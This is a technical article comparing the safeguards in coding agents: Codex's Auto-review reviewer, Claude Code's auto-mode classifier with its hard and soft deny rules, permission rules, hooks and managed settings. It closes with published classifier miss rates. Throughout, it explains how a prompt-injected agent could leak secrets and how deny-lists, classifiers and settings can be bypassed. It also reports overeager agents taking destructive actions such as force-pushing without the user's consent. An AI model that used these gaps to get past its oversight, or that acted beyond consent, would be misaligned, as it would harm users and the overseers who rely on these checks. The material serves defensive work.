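OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox and reviews only actions that go beyond the sandbox's limits. By default, the agent can read files, edit within chosen folders and run local commands, without network access. When it needs to go further, it asks for approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the requests that trigger a review include shell commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the chosen folders, some calls to outside tools, and visits to a new website in the agent's browser.

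*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) includes an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times instead of three, so the reviewer cut interruptions by a factor of 240. These proportions depend on the work and on how a team sets up the sandbox.

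The snapshot is a better measure of convenience than of safety. A good reviewer would approve 99% of requests if nearly all of them were harmless, but a careless reviewer would too. The safety of the 9,280 unreviewed actions depended entirely on the sandbox. If a team has allowed access to a website from the sandbox in advance, the agent can send data there without a review.

In the example, Codex's default sandbox would block the upload because it has no network access. The agent could then ask permission to run the upload outside the sandbox, and the reviewer would have more information than Claude Code's classifier does. The reviewer reads a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does.

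Codex's developers have had practical reasons to keep tool results in the transcript the reviewer sees. In an earlier version, if a conversation contained too much user text, the program replaced the entire transcript with a short placeholder. Lin explained in *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget* that the reviewer could then lose the recent tool call and result that showed what it was reviewing, especially for network requests. A request to connect to a server means little without the command that prompted it. Another code change, Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, kept the agent's own justification in the record of the proposed action, which is the sort of text that Anthropic removes.

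A reviewer that can read the setup guide can notice that the outside address came from the guide and not from the user. In its policy, OpenAI asks the reviewer to block actions that follow untrusted instructions against the user's wishes, which is easier when the reviewer can see those instructions. But it then also reads the attacker's sentence and whatever the hijacked agent has written in support of it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, but they don't say whether text in tool results was responsible. Trajectory Labs' comparison can't show which design is better, because the agents differed in their underlying models as well as their reviewers.

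OpenAI gives the decision to a separate agent because the main agent is trained to complete the task and may treat an approval step as an obstacle. A reviewer with a narrower job is not under that pressure, and OpenAI can test and improve the reviewer's policy separately. At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the summer of 2026. Trębacz and colleagues do not present Auto-review as protection against a scheming model, which could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

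*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company combines the reviewer with other controls. The company's network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some outright and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorised it.

### Checks on subagents

Agents often delegate part of a task to subagents, which makes it harder to tell what the user authorised. The main agent's instructions appear in the subagent's transcript where a user's message would normally be, so to a classifier that saw only that transcript, any delegated task would look like the user's request. If the main agent had followed the planted line and delegated the upload, the subagent's request to run it would look authorised.

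Claude Code checks a subagent's task description before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request. If the task looks dangerous, the subagent never runs. While a subagent is working, each of its actions goes through the same checks in the same order as the main agent's actions, and Claude Code ignores any looser permission mode in the subagent's configuration.

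The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, because a subagent with a harmless task may have read an injection while working. It reviews the subagent's actions and final report before the main agent reads the report. If it detects a problem, it only adds a warning, as the injection screen does. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent gets a note to verify the work. This check comes too late to stop a leak the subagent has already caused, but it can keep a hijacked subagent from misleading the main agent. The classifier also checks messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

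### After a denial

Both products let the agent keep working after a first denial. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent as a tool result. According to Anthropic's description in March, the denial comes with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. The stated reason is usually just a rule name, such as "Data Exfiltration", but it may be a broader category, such as "Sensitive Information Leakage", when the server does the review. Codex gives the agent the reviewer's rationale, with instructions not to seek the same outcome indirectly and to stop and ask the user if it has no safer alternative.

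Sending the agent an explanation of each denial makes false alarms tolerable, because the agent can usually try again instead of abandoning the task. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received. Cursor, another maker of coding agents, also sends its classifier's explanation back to the agent, and says that its own Auto-review mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats.

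Letting the agent try again also gives a hijacked agent more chances, so both products limit repeated denials.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials overall | 20 in a session | 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit, with a user present | Claude Code asks the user to approve actions | Codex ends the turn |

A turn is the work that follows one message from the user. In Codex, any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. In Claude Code, the session total of denials keeps rising until it reaches 20, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

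Scripted runs of Claude Code have no user to prompt. In March, these runs ended when they reached a limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. A few false alarms therefore no longer end a long overnight job, but the limits also no longer stop a hijacked agent that keeps trying variations of the same leak. Each variation still has to pass the classifier, but a team that depends on these runs has more reason to restrict the network as well.

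Sometimes the classifier returns no verdict, for instance when the connection fails. Claude Code denies the action in most of these cases, so an attacker usually gains nothing by making the check fail. According to Anthropic, with server-side review, Claude Code stops the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict, and a scripted run ends with an error. Codex reports timeouts to the agent separately from denials and tells it that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe.

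If the server doesn't offer reviews for a session, Claude Code usually goes back to sending its own classifier requests. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic narrowed this fallback for users who have turned off telemetry or the feature flags that Claude Code fetches from Anthropic. Unless these users have chosen the older classifier, Claude Code now asks them about actions the server can't check, or denies those actions. The change doesn't affect sessions on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms.

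Both products let a user approve a denied action for another try. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions for the user to choose from. Codex has a similar list and records the approval for a single retry of that exact action. In both products, the action goes through review again with the user's approval as evidence, and the reviewer can still refuse it. Codex's reviewer refuses when its policy puts the action in a class that users cannot override.

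## Hard deny rules inside a classifier

Claude Code also blocks some actions even when the user approves them, and users and companies can block more with hard deny rules. The action classifier applies these rules even if the user asked for the action or a listed exception covers it. One example in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* is "Never send repository contents to third-party code-review APIs".

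The classifier receives that sentence verbatim, without a list of such services or a pattern to search for. It has to decide whether each proposed command sends repository contents anywhere and whether the recipient is a third-party code-review service.

### The order of precedence

Anthropic ranks the classifier's rules and the user's wishes in four tiers:

1. Hard deny rules come first. If one applies, the classifier blocks the action, whatever the user or the exceptions say.
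2. Soft deny rules also block, but the next two tiers can lift the block.
3. Exceptions lift soft blocks that they match. One default exception covers placeholder passwords in test files, but not a value copied from a real secret.
4. Specific user intent lifts the soft blocks that remain, if the user's message directly describes the exact action the agent is about to take.

Anthropic illustrates the fourth tier with a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch and can erase colleagues' work. A default soft rule blocks it unless the user names both the destructive operation and its target, so the classifier allows it if the user writes "Force-push this branch". "Clean up the repo" isn't enough, even if the agent decides that rewriting the history is the best way to do that, because the user might have meant deleting unused files or tidying the formatting.

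Anthropic says "You can force-push" is not enough approval because it doesn't specify the branch. An approval also covers only one action unless the user makes clear that it is standing. If a company put force-pushing on its hard deny list, the classifier would have to refuse even "force-push this branch".

### Which default rules are hard

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 post that it designed the classifier never to approve a category of actions that includes data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets somewhere external. Yet its documentation lists several blocks on data sharing that a user can clear with a specific request. Those blocks must be soft, because no request can clear a hard one.

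The September version of *Configure auto mode* supports this reading by describing the built-in hard list as a single rule against data exfiltration. Soft rules cover force-pushing, running code straight from the internet, deploying to production and bypassing auto mode. The table lists the hard rule alongside the soft rules most relevant to leaks.

| Action | Rule | What clears the block |
|---|---|---|
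| Data exfiltration | Hard | Nothing in auto mode |
| Putting content from a sensitive file or folder into a commit, push, public snippet or package | Soft | The user names the source and the destination |
| Including sensitive details in text that goes to other people | Soft | The user authorises those details for that recipient |
| Posting a link that itself contains the shared content, on a public paste service | Soft | The user names the service |
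| Pushing to a third party's repository | Soft | The user names the repository |
| Committing a change that would send secrets out when it runs | Soft | The user names that effect, not just the commit |

The line between sharing governed by the soft rules and exfiltration is less clear. The documentation's sample printout of the rules omits the text of the hard rule. Users can print the full rule, but the server's version may differ from the printout.

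The post and the documentation are consistent if exfiltration means sending data to a place its owner has not approved, because a user who names the data and the recipient has approved the transfer. They are also consistent if the hard rule covers only flagrant cases, such as passwords going to an unknown server, and the soft rules cover the doubtful ones. On either reading, the August post is too broad if taken to cover every transfer to an outside party. A user who names the data and the recipient can expect the soft block to clear, but the classifier may still treat the transfer as exfiltration and refuse it.

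The hard list has also changed. Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published in March, contains excerpts from the launch-day exceptions and soft rules, which already included force-pushing. Anthropic added the hard-deny setting on 8 May, according to the *Claude Code Daily Briefing* (2026). A third-party guide from June, *Auto Mode*, lists two built-in hard rules, one against exfiltration and one against bypassing auto mode. By September, the second had become a soft rule.

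A company that uses the built-in list receives such changes automatically. If it needs a particular prohibition to remain a hard rule, it should also write its own rule for it.

### Why exfiltration is in the hard category

Anthropic's post doesn't explain the choice, but the reason may be that leaks can't be undone. After a mistaken force-push, a colleague who still has the old version of the branch can often restore it, but nobody can take back source code once a stranger has copied it. A wrongly refused transfer usually delays the user by a minute or two, so it makes sense to accept more mistaken refusals for transfers than for actions that people can undo.

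A hard rule also requires the classifier to decide only whether an action matches the rule. Under a soft rule, it must then decide whether the user's message authorises the action, and it can get this wrong even if the user is careful. For example, developers often paste error messages and bug reports into their requests, and the classifier could mistake a sentence in the pasted text for the user's own instruction. If no request can authorise exfiltration, this mistake can't lead the classifier to allow it.

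However, the classifier also refuses some transfers that the user wants. If a developer asks the agent to send part of a private codebase to an outside contractor and the classifier treats this as exfiltration, repeating the request more precisely won't help. The developer has to either leave auto mode and approve the action at a permission prompt, or run the command themselves.

If the destination belongs to the company, it is better to list it as trusted. The hard rule then stays in force, but the destination no longer counts as external, so the next developer won't get the same refusal.

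### What counts as external

Users and companies can extend the trust boundary beyond the working directory and its remotes by writing environment entries, which are short prose descriptions of their systems. Anthropic advises writing them as if describing the infrastructure to a new engineer.

Some entries list what is inside the boundary, such as source-control organisations, internal domains, cloud storage and package registries. Most of these are empty at first, so the classifier treats even the company's own cloud storage as external until someone lists it. Public snippet services are also external by default, so a team that uses one for internal sharing has to list it.

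Other entries identify sensitive data and the people who may receive it. If a company lists the location of its customer records, the classifier can protect that location without inferring from a file's contents whether it is sensitive. If a company lists a destination as trusted, the classifier lets the agent send data there, but Anthropic does not extend this trust to destructive actions or the use of credentials on the same system.

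The classifier also treats a repository as private unless there is evidence that it is public, such as the repository's host and name or a message from the user. The agent could look up the repository's visibility with a command, but Claude Code leaves tool results like this one out of the classifier's input. This is one reason the separate check on the destinations of pushes and pull requests is useful.

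Assuming that a repository is private keeps the classifier from blocking ordinary work, since most company code belongs in private repositories. The risk is that the classifier might let the agent push confidential plans to a public repository if nothing in its input shows that the repository is public. When visibility is uncertain, the classifier does not block a push for that reason alone but applies its other rules to the content.

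### Secrets, personal data and confidential material

Under the rules, whether a repository is private matters for confidential material, such as unreleased code, but not for secrets, such as passwords and access keys. The rules treat personal data and data that others have entrusted to the company as strictly as secrets.

| Material | Pushed to a private repository | Pushed to a public repository |
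|---|---|---|
| The repository's own code | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Confidential material from elsewhere | Acceptable | Blocked |
| Secrets, personal data and entrusted data | Privacy alone does not make it acceptable | Blocked |

A private repository suits confidential code because it limits access to people who work on the project. It is a poor place for a database password because everyone with access to the code would also get the password, and the version history would keep it even after someone deleted the file. The only exception to the strict treatment of personal data is that a repository of personal configuration files may contain the personal data that normally belongs there.

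The classifier treats anything the agent first read outside the working repository as foreign to that repository. If the agent copies a function from a private project into a public one, the function still counts as foreign, even if the user directed the copying. Without this condition, an agent could make private code publishable by copying it into a public project.

A default exception still lets the agent read the .env file and send a credential to the service it belongs to. An agent testing a payment feature may send the payment company's key to that company, but sending the same key to the outside address in the planted setup guide is a leak.

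### One push, three destinations

Suppose a developer working in a company's private repository asks the agent to finish a billing feature and push it. The agent writes and commits the code, then proposes a push. The classifier's verdict depends on where the push would go, even if the commit is the same.

The classifier allows the push if it goes to the team's private repository, which was configured before the session began. By default, this applies to any branch, including the main one, except branches whose names mark them as deployment targets, such as "production", which the classifier evaluates separately. The classifier also checks what the commit contains. If the agent had accidentally included the .env file, the push should fail even though the destination is trusted.

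Suppose the company also publishes some of its software in a public repository, which the developer configured as a second remote before the session. The destination is trusted, but the billing code comes from a private repository, and the default rules block sending such code to any public destination. The same push would be routine if the developer had been working in the public repository from the start and the billing feature were part of that project.

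The third destination is a remote that the agent adds during the session, perhaps to get around a failed push. The classifier blocks the addition unless the user named the new remote. It also treats a push to any remote added during the session as a push to an external destination. If it trusted every configured remote, a hijacked agent could add the attacker's repository as a remote and then push to it.

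If the developer had asked the agent to add a particular backup server and push there, the request would clear the soft block on adding the remote. The outcome of the push would be harder to predict, because naming an external repository clears the soft rule on third-party pushes, but sending private code outside the boundary also fits the August post's description of exfiltration. If the company owns the server, listing it in the environment entries removes most of the doubt.

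### A hard rule can still miss a leak

A hard rule is unconditional only once the classifier recognises that it applies. The rule stops a leak only if the leak reaches the classifier and the classifier identifies it as a leak. A soft rule stops the leak only if the classifier also avoids mistakenly finding an exception or a request that permits the action.

leaks stopped under a hard rule = share that reach the classifier × share that it recognises

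leaks stopped under a soft rule = share that reach the classifier × share that it recognises × share that it does not wrongly excuse

As an invented example, suppose that 95% of leaks reach the classifier, that it recognises 90% of those, and that a soft rule would wrongly excuse 5% of the ones it recognises. A hard rule would then stop 85.5% of leaks, about four percentage points more than the soft rule's 81.2%, but more than one leak in seven would still get through.

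Some actions never reach the classifier because a permission rule has already approved them, so a hard deny rule inside the classifier cannot block them. Suspending all allow rules for shell commands reduces the number of actions that bypass the classifier.

Other leaks reach the classifier but don't look like leaks. A command may start an existing script whose code is not in the transcript, or push to a public repository that the classifier mistakes for a private one. In both cases, the classifier could apply the hard rule correctly to the facts it has and still allow the leak. It can also misjudge a case when it has every relevant fact.

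Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its August post, writing that auto mode "relies on classification systems and therefore does not eliminate risk". That risk applies to hard rules as much as to soft ones. For a prohibition that must not depend on a model's judgment, Anthropic directs companies to use deny rules that Claude Code enforces by matching before the classifier runs.

### Who may write the rules

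Claude Code accepts classifier rules from a developer's personal settings, from settings a company manages for all its developers, and from settings supplied at the start of a session, which is useful for automation. It ignores rules stored in a project's folder, even in the file for a developer's local preferences, because a repository could include a copy of that file and a build step could write to it.

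An attacker who could write these settings could bypass the hard rule against exfiltration without removing it, by adding a single environment entry that lists the attacker's server as a trusted domain. Sending data there would then no longer count as sending it outside.

Text from a repository can still influence the rules indirectly. Claude Code has a setup command that drafts environment entries from the project's README, configuration files and remotes, among other sources. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole, so a developer who runs the command in an unfamiliar repository should check every destination in the draft before accepting it.

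Claude Code combines the rules from all permitted sources. Developers can add to the company's lists but cannot remove the company's entries. They can still override its soft rules, because exceptions from any permitted source take precedence over soft rules. For example, if a company adds a soft rule against uploading crash reports to outside services and a developer adds an exception for one such service, the classifier will let that developer's agent upload reports there. Anthropic therefore describes the combination as additive and "not a hard policy boundary".

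Such exceptions can't override a company's hard deny rule, but a developer may still be able to weaken the rule by adding environment entries. A rule against sending data to "external services" depends on what counts as external, and a developer can list more destinations as trusted. A rule that names the forbidden service is harder to weaken this way.

A developer can also discard built-in rules through personal settings. According to the September documentation, a custom list replaces the built-in one unless it contains a marker that keeps the defaults. Someone who adds one hard rule without the marker loses the built-in rule against exfiltration. Claude Code's settings screen inserts the marker when a user adds a first rule, so the mistake is more likely in a hand-edited file. A separate command has a model review custom rules and flag ambiguous ones, which is useful because the classifier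 has to interpret their wording.

### Codex's limits on user approval

In Codex, what a user may authorise depends mainly on how risky the action is. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions when its policy allows them. A high-risk action needs sufficient authorisation from the user and must not match a deny rule in the policy. The reviewer denies critical-risk actions even if the user has authorised them.

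Codex's denials of critical-risk actions, and of high-risk actions that match a deny rule, therefore resemble hard deny rules. But the reviewer model also assigns the risk level, so its judgment determines whether the user's approval can count. A clear request may be enough to allow a transfer of private code that the reviewer rates as high-risk, but not if it rates the same transfer as critical. In Claude Code, the rule lists determine in advance which prohibitions a request can waive, although the classifier still decides which rule an action falls under.

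OpenAI's reviewer gives some weight to the user's wishes when judging exfiltration. An early version of its instructions, in the code change *prompt changes to guardian*, described sending private workspace data or credentials to external or untrusted systems as always risky. However, Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer approves nominally risky actions when the user explicitly requests them.

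In Codex, a company can replace the part of the policy that describes its own organisation. Individual users can write a local policy, but the company's takes precedence. A developer cannot weaken the company's policy with a local exception, whereas local exceptions in Claude Code can weaken a company's soft rules. The reviewer in Codex still has to interpret the policy correctly, and OpenAI says that Auto-review is not a deterministic security guarantee.

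## Deny-lists enforced by program code

The host program enforces a deny-list by refusing any tool call that matches it, without relying on a model's interpretation. According to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md influence what the agent tries to do but, unlike permission rules, don't change what Claude Code allows.

### How Claude Code applies its rules

Each rule names a tool and can add a condition in parentheses. `Read(.env)` covers files named .env, `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` covers pages fetched from one host, and `Bash(git push *)` covers shell commands that begin with "git push". The asterisk stands for any text.

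Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, which ask the user for approval, and then allow rules. It applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If a team denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which only lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses to list the files. To permit this, the team would have to replace the broad deny rule with narrower ones.

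File rules allow limited exceptions within the deny list. A team can block every file whose name ends in .env and then exempt sample.env with a pattern that starts with an exclamation mark. The exemption works only on rules from the same settings source, so an exemption in a repository's settings can't cancel a company's rule.

According to Anthropic, deny rules apply in every permission mode, including bypassPermissions, which skips approval prompts and in which allow rules have no effect. A deny rule in any settings file also overrides an allow rule in any other. The documented exception involves mods, which are installed extensions that can answer permission checks. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the machine has no managed settings (settings a company controls centrally) and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. If the machine has managed settings or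 the session uses one of those logins, the call stays blocked by default.

Claude Code tends to apply deny rules broadly and allow rules narrowly when a path is ambiguous. For a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, a deny rule applies if either the link or its target matches, while an allow rule applies only if both do. If a link inside the project points to a login key that a deny rule protects, Claude Code refuses to read the key through that link.

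A deny rule can look correct and still fail to protect the intended files. Claude Code accepts `Grep(docs/**)`, but the rule doesn't stop searches of the docs folder, because only Read and Edit rules govern paths. In a developer's personal settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` protects a folder inside Claude Code's configuration directory, not the project's secrets folder. Teams should therefore test each rule by asking the agent to try the forbidden action on a harmless file.

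### Removing a tool or blocking some of its uses

A deny rule that consists only of a tool's name, such as `Bash` for the shell, removes the tool from the model's context. A rule with a condition, such as `Bash(git push *)`, leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls when the agent attempts them.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, has separate options for hiding a tool from the model and for denying its use. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* recommends hiding a tool when the user doesn't want the model to waste attempts on it. If a session specifies both a list of available tools and a list of excluded tools, the program applies the list of available tools and ignores the other.

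Removing a tool is more reliable than blocking a command, because the agent must call a tool by name and the host program can recognise that name without interpreting anything. But another tool may be able to do the same job. If a team removes WebFetch but keeps the shell, the agent can still reach the internet through shell commands. Removing the shell closes that route, but it also stops the agent from running the tests.

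### One compound command, part by part

A single line of shell text can contain several commands. Suppose a developer has asked for a test run, and the settings allow `Bash(npm test *)` and deny `Bash(git push *)`. The agent proposes this line:

`cd api && timeout 60 npm test && git push origin main`

Claude Code handles it as follows:

1. It splits the line at each `&&` into three commands. It also splits at semicolons, pipes and line breaks, among other separators.
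2. It strips `timeout 60`, a wrapper that stops another command after 60 seconds. The built-in list of wrappers also includes `time`, `nice` and `nohup`, and users can't change it.
3. It compares each part with the rules. Moving to a folder inside the project counts as read-only, and the test command matches the allow rule. The push matches the deny rule.
4. It refuses the whole line, so the tests don't run either. The agent can propose the first two parts again on their own.

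A deny rule blocks the whole command line if any part of it matches, including a command nested inside a loop or a subshell. Approval requires every part to qualify, so permission to run the tests doesn't also permit a push on the same line. If the settings had no rule about pushing, a line with both would go to the developer in Manual mode or to the classifier in auto mode.

### What a command rule doesn't cover

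A command rule matches a command as the agent usually writes it, but the agent can also run the same program with text that the rule doesn't match, or from inside a script. Anthropic therefore says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". It also says that patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments, such as a rule meant to limit a download program to one website, are fragile. It advises denying the download programs, letting the agent fetch pages from approved domains through WebFetch, and adding the sandbox's network limits if the restriction must hold.

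File rules have a similar gap. `Read(.env)` applies to Claude Code's file tools and to the shell file commands it recognises, but not to a program that opens the file directly. This is partly useful, because a project's tests may need the database password in `.env`. But a test that prints its settings when it fails could put the password in the agent's context.

How much the gap matters depends on why the agent is about to leak something. An agent that pushes to the wrong repository by mistake will normally write the push in the usual way, and the rule will stop it. A hijacked agent may have instructions to avoid the usual form. An overeager agent that can't push might look for another way to deliver the code, like the agents in the auto mode stress test that edited files when a command-line tool was missing.

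The operating system can enforce a denial without this weakness, because it acts when a process tries to open a file or a connection, regardless of how the command was written. Zed is another code editor with an agent. Its *Sandboxing* documentation describes tool permissions as of limited use when the agent runs a complicated script, and Zed relies on the operating system to block restricted resources.

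### Allow-lists and deny-lists fail differently

Whoever writes a deny-list has to think of every harmful action in advance. A forgotten action goes through to the next check, if there is one, and nobody notices the omission until something leaks. If an allow-list omits a harmless command, the developer gets an unnecessary prompt or a scripted run refuses the command, and someone adds it to the list. Allow-lists are therefore safer for shell commands, where the harmful possibilities are endless and a project needs only a few dozen commands, as long as the entries aren't too broad. Deny-lists work best when the forbidden thing can be named exactly, such as one tool or one outside service.

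Claude Code's syntax reflects this difference. A deny rule can match a single setting of a tool call, such as the model a subagent would use, but an allow rule can't, because one acceptable setting doesn't establish that the whole call is safe. Putting `mcp__*` in the deny list removes every tool provided by a Model Context Protocol server, but Claude Code ignores the same pattern in the allow list.

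The coding tool Cursor withdrew its deny-list after outsiders defeated it. According to Information Security Buzz, researchers at the security firm Backslash found at least four ways for a compromised agent to get around the list, and Cursor confirmed that it would deprecate the feature in version 1.3. The current documentation, Cursor's *Run Modes*, offers three modes, and none of them has a deny-list:

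- Allowlist runs listed actions without approval.
- Auto-review adds a sandbox and a classifier.
- Run Everything skips the checks.

Users can still write "block instructions" in plain English for Auto-review, but these only make the classifier more likely to block. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes the modes as best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary.

Backslash's findings are good evidence that a command deny-list can't contain a hijacked agent. They are weaker evidence for removing the list, since it could still have caught mistaken commands written in the usual way. Anthropic has kept its deny rules and documented this limit. That serves users who read the documentation better than removing the rules would, but users who don't read it may trust the rules too much.

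### Rules in Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI

Other coding tools also match commands against rules, but they differ in which rule wins and in what the strictest rule can do.

| Tool | Which rule wins | Strictest result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Refusal |
| Codex | The most restrictive match | Refusal to run outside the sandbox |
| Copilot CLI | Deny over allow | Refusal |
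| Copilot in VS Code | Ask over allow | A prompt |
| Gemini CLI | The highest priority number | Refusal |

In Codex, a rule specifies the first words of a command and one of three decisions: allow, prompt or forbidden. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the feature as experimental. The rules control what may run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox still restricts a command that matches none of them. A rule can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rules, which catches some mistakes before the rules are applied.

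Codex splits a simple chain of commands into parts, as Claude Code does, but it treats a more complex script as one command. This prevents a rule that allows one command from approving the rest of a script, but it also means that a rule forbidding a command doesn't match a script that contains it. Administrators can compensate for this with a rule that requires approval whenever a command starts a shell, the example OpenAI gives in its instructions for centrally managed requirements.

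GitHub Copilot enforces deny rules more strictly in its CLI than in the VS Code editor. In Copilot CLI, a deny rule holds even if the user has allowed all tools or saved an approval for the same action. In VS Code, a command rule set to "false" only asks for confirmation, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The rule can't force a prompt for a command that Copilot has already approved as read-only or sandboxed. A team that moved its rules from the terminal to the editor could therefore wrongly assume that the commands were still blocked. Microsoft calls command matching best effort and recommends sandboxing to restrict access to files or the network.

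Google's Gemini CLI has no fixed preference for deny rules. Google's *Policy engine* ranks rules by a number:

final priority = tier base + (rule's own priority ÷ 1,000)

The tier base is 1 for built-in rules, 4 for a user's rules and 5 for an administrator's, and a rule's own priority runs from 0 to 999. A user's allow rule can score at most 4.999, so an administrator's deny rule, which scores at least 5, always overrides it. Within one tier, however, an allow rule with priority 200 overrides a deny rule with priority 100. This makes exceptions easy to write, but anyone auditing the policy has to compare numbers to learn whether a deny rule takes effect.

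Google has also replaced an older tool-exclusion setting with deny rules in this system. Rules stored in a project's folder currently have no effect, so deny rules that a team commits to its repository do not protect it.

### Hooks run an organisation's own check

When a pattern can't express a rule, a company can write its own program to check tool calls. Claude Code runs this program, called a hook, before each tool call it applies to and passes it the call's details. The hook can refuse the call, force a permission prompt, or let the call proceed without one. For example, a hook could extract the web addresses from a shell command and refuse the command if any address is outside an approved set.

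Hooks can add restrictions to the deny-list but can't remove any. If a hook approves a call that a deny rule forbids, Claude Code still refuses the call. A hook's refusal overrides any allow rule, so a company can allow all shell commands and have a hook reject a few. This recreates a deny-list, with the same risk of leaving out a command that should be blocked.

A hook can also fail to block a dangerous action if its code is faulty or the conditions for running it are too narrow. In an example from Anthropic, a short script refuses commands that contain "rm -rf", which deletes whole folders. Claude Code runs the script only for shell commands that match `rm *`, so the script never checks commands that don't match. A hook that crashes usually lets the action proceed, unless the company has set it to block on failure.

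### Rules that a developer can't remove

Personal deny rules protect against accidents, but the developer can delete them. Companies can instead put rules in managed settings, which Claude Code ranks above personal settings, project settings and command-line options. Companies can deliver these settings from Anthropic's servers, through device-management software, or as a file in a system folder. Developers can add their own deny rules but can't remove the company's.

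The `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except those in the managed settings. This stops developers from approving risky commands in advance. Claude Code also ignores developers' own deny rules, so the company has to copy any that it relies on into the managed settings.

Claude Code handles most errors in a managed policy cautiously. If it can't read the deny list, it also doesn't apply the allow rules beside it, and if the file isn't valid JSON (the text format of the settings), it refuses to start. If a single rule is invalid, it skips that rule and gives a warning. But if the policy file is the only source of the policy and the operating system denies access to it, sessions start without the policy.

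A company can also disable its own rules by accident. By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked source of managed settings and ignores most of what the others contain. If a company keeps deny rules in a file on every laptop and an administrator later sends an unrelated setting from Anthropic's servers, the server's settings outrank the file, and its deny rules stop applying unless the company has turned on merging. The `/status` command shows which sources Claude Code skipped.

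Managed settings don't restrict other programs, so a developer can avoid them by using a different coding agent. A developer with administrator rights on the laptop can also edit the policy file. Anthropic suggests having device-management software restore the file on a schedule.

### An example policy

A company that wants to reduce leaks from its developers' laptops might put the following lines in its managed settings. The first four are deny rules.

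| Line | What it does | What it doesn't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| `Read(.env)` | Stops the file tools and recognised shell commands from reading .env files in the project | A program that the agent runs can still open the file |
| `Bash(git push *)` | Blocks pushes written in the usual way, alone or in a compound command | Other ways of pushing may get through, and the rule also blocks pushes to the team's own repository |
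| `WebFetch(domain:paste.example.com)` | Stops the fetch tool from contacting one snippet service | The rule doesn't cover the service's subdomains or other snippet services, and shell commands need a separate network limit |
| `mcp__*` | Removes every tool that comes from a Model Context Protocol server | Shell commands may still reach the same services |
| `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly: true` | Ignores permission rules from developers and repositories | Other coding agents, and developers who can edit the policy file, remain outside its control |

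If the agent followed the planted line in the setup guide, the first rule would block it from opening the .env file with the file-reading tool. No rule covers a shell command that uploads the file, so in auto mode the classifier would still have to check that command.

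## How much the classifiers catch and miss

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's classifier. One of its tests used a thousand attempts to send data out, some of them much like the upload in the example. Anthropic ran the quick filter and the slower check on three collections of actions:

- 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, to measure false alarms;
- 52 real overeager actions, from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards;
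- 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, including web requests that carried sensitive data and pushes to untrusted repositories, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but causes most of the misses. In the exfiltration test, the filter let 18 attempts through, and the slower check cleared another 39 that the filter had flagged. Used alone, the filter would miss fewer than one in fifty of these attempts but would block about one harmless action in twelve.

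Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", since those 52 actions came from real work. The exfiltration test is more relevant to leaks but less realistic, because Anthropic generated the attempts.

### Most misses are mistakes about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that a command was dangerous because it would overwrite a branch's history or delete something, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" without mentioning force-pushing. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that one approval as permission for the new action.

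Danger is usually visible in the command itself, but to judge consent, the classifier has to compare a specific command with a vague sentence that the user may have written an hour earlier for another purpose. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter reading of consent would presumably block more actions that users had asked for.

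Hard deny rules avoid this kind of mistake, but the March figures predate them. The synthetic exfiltration attempts may have been easier to catch than the overeager actions partly because less in them looked like consent.

### How precise the March figures are

A miss rate of 17% on 52 overeager actions means about nine misses. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. For the exfiltration attempts, the interval is much narrower, from about 4.4% to 7.3%.

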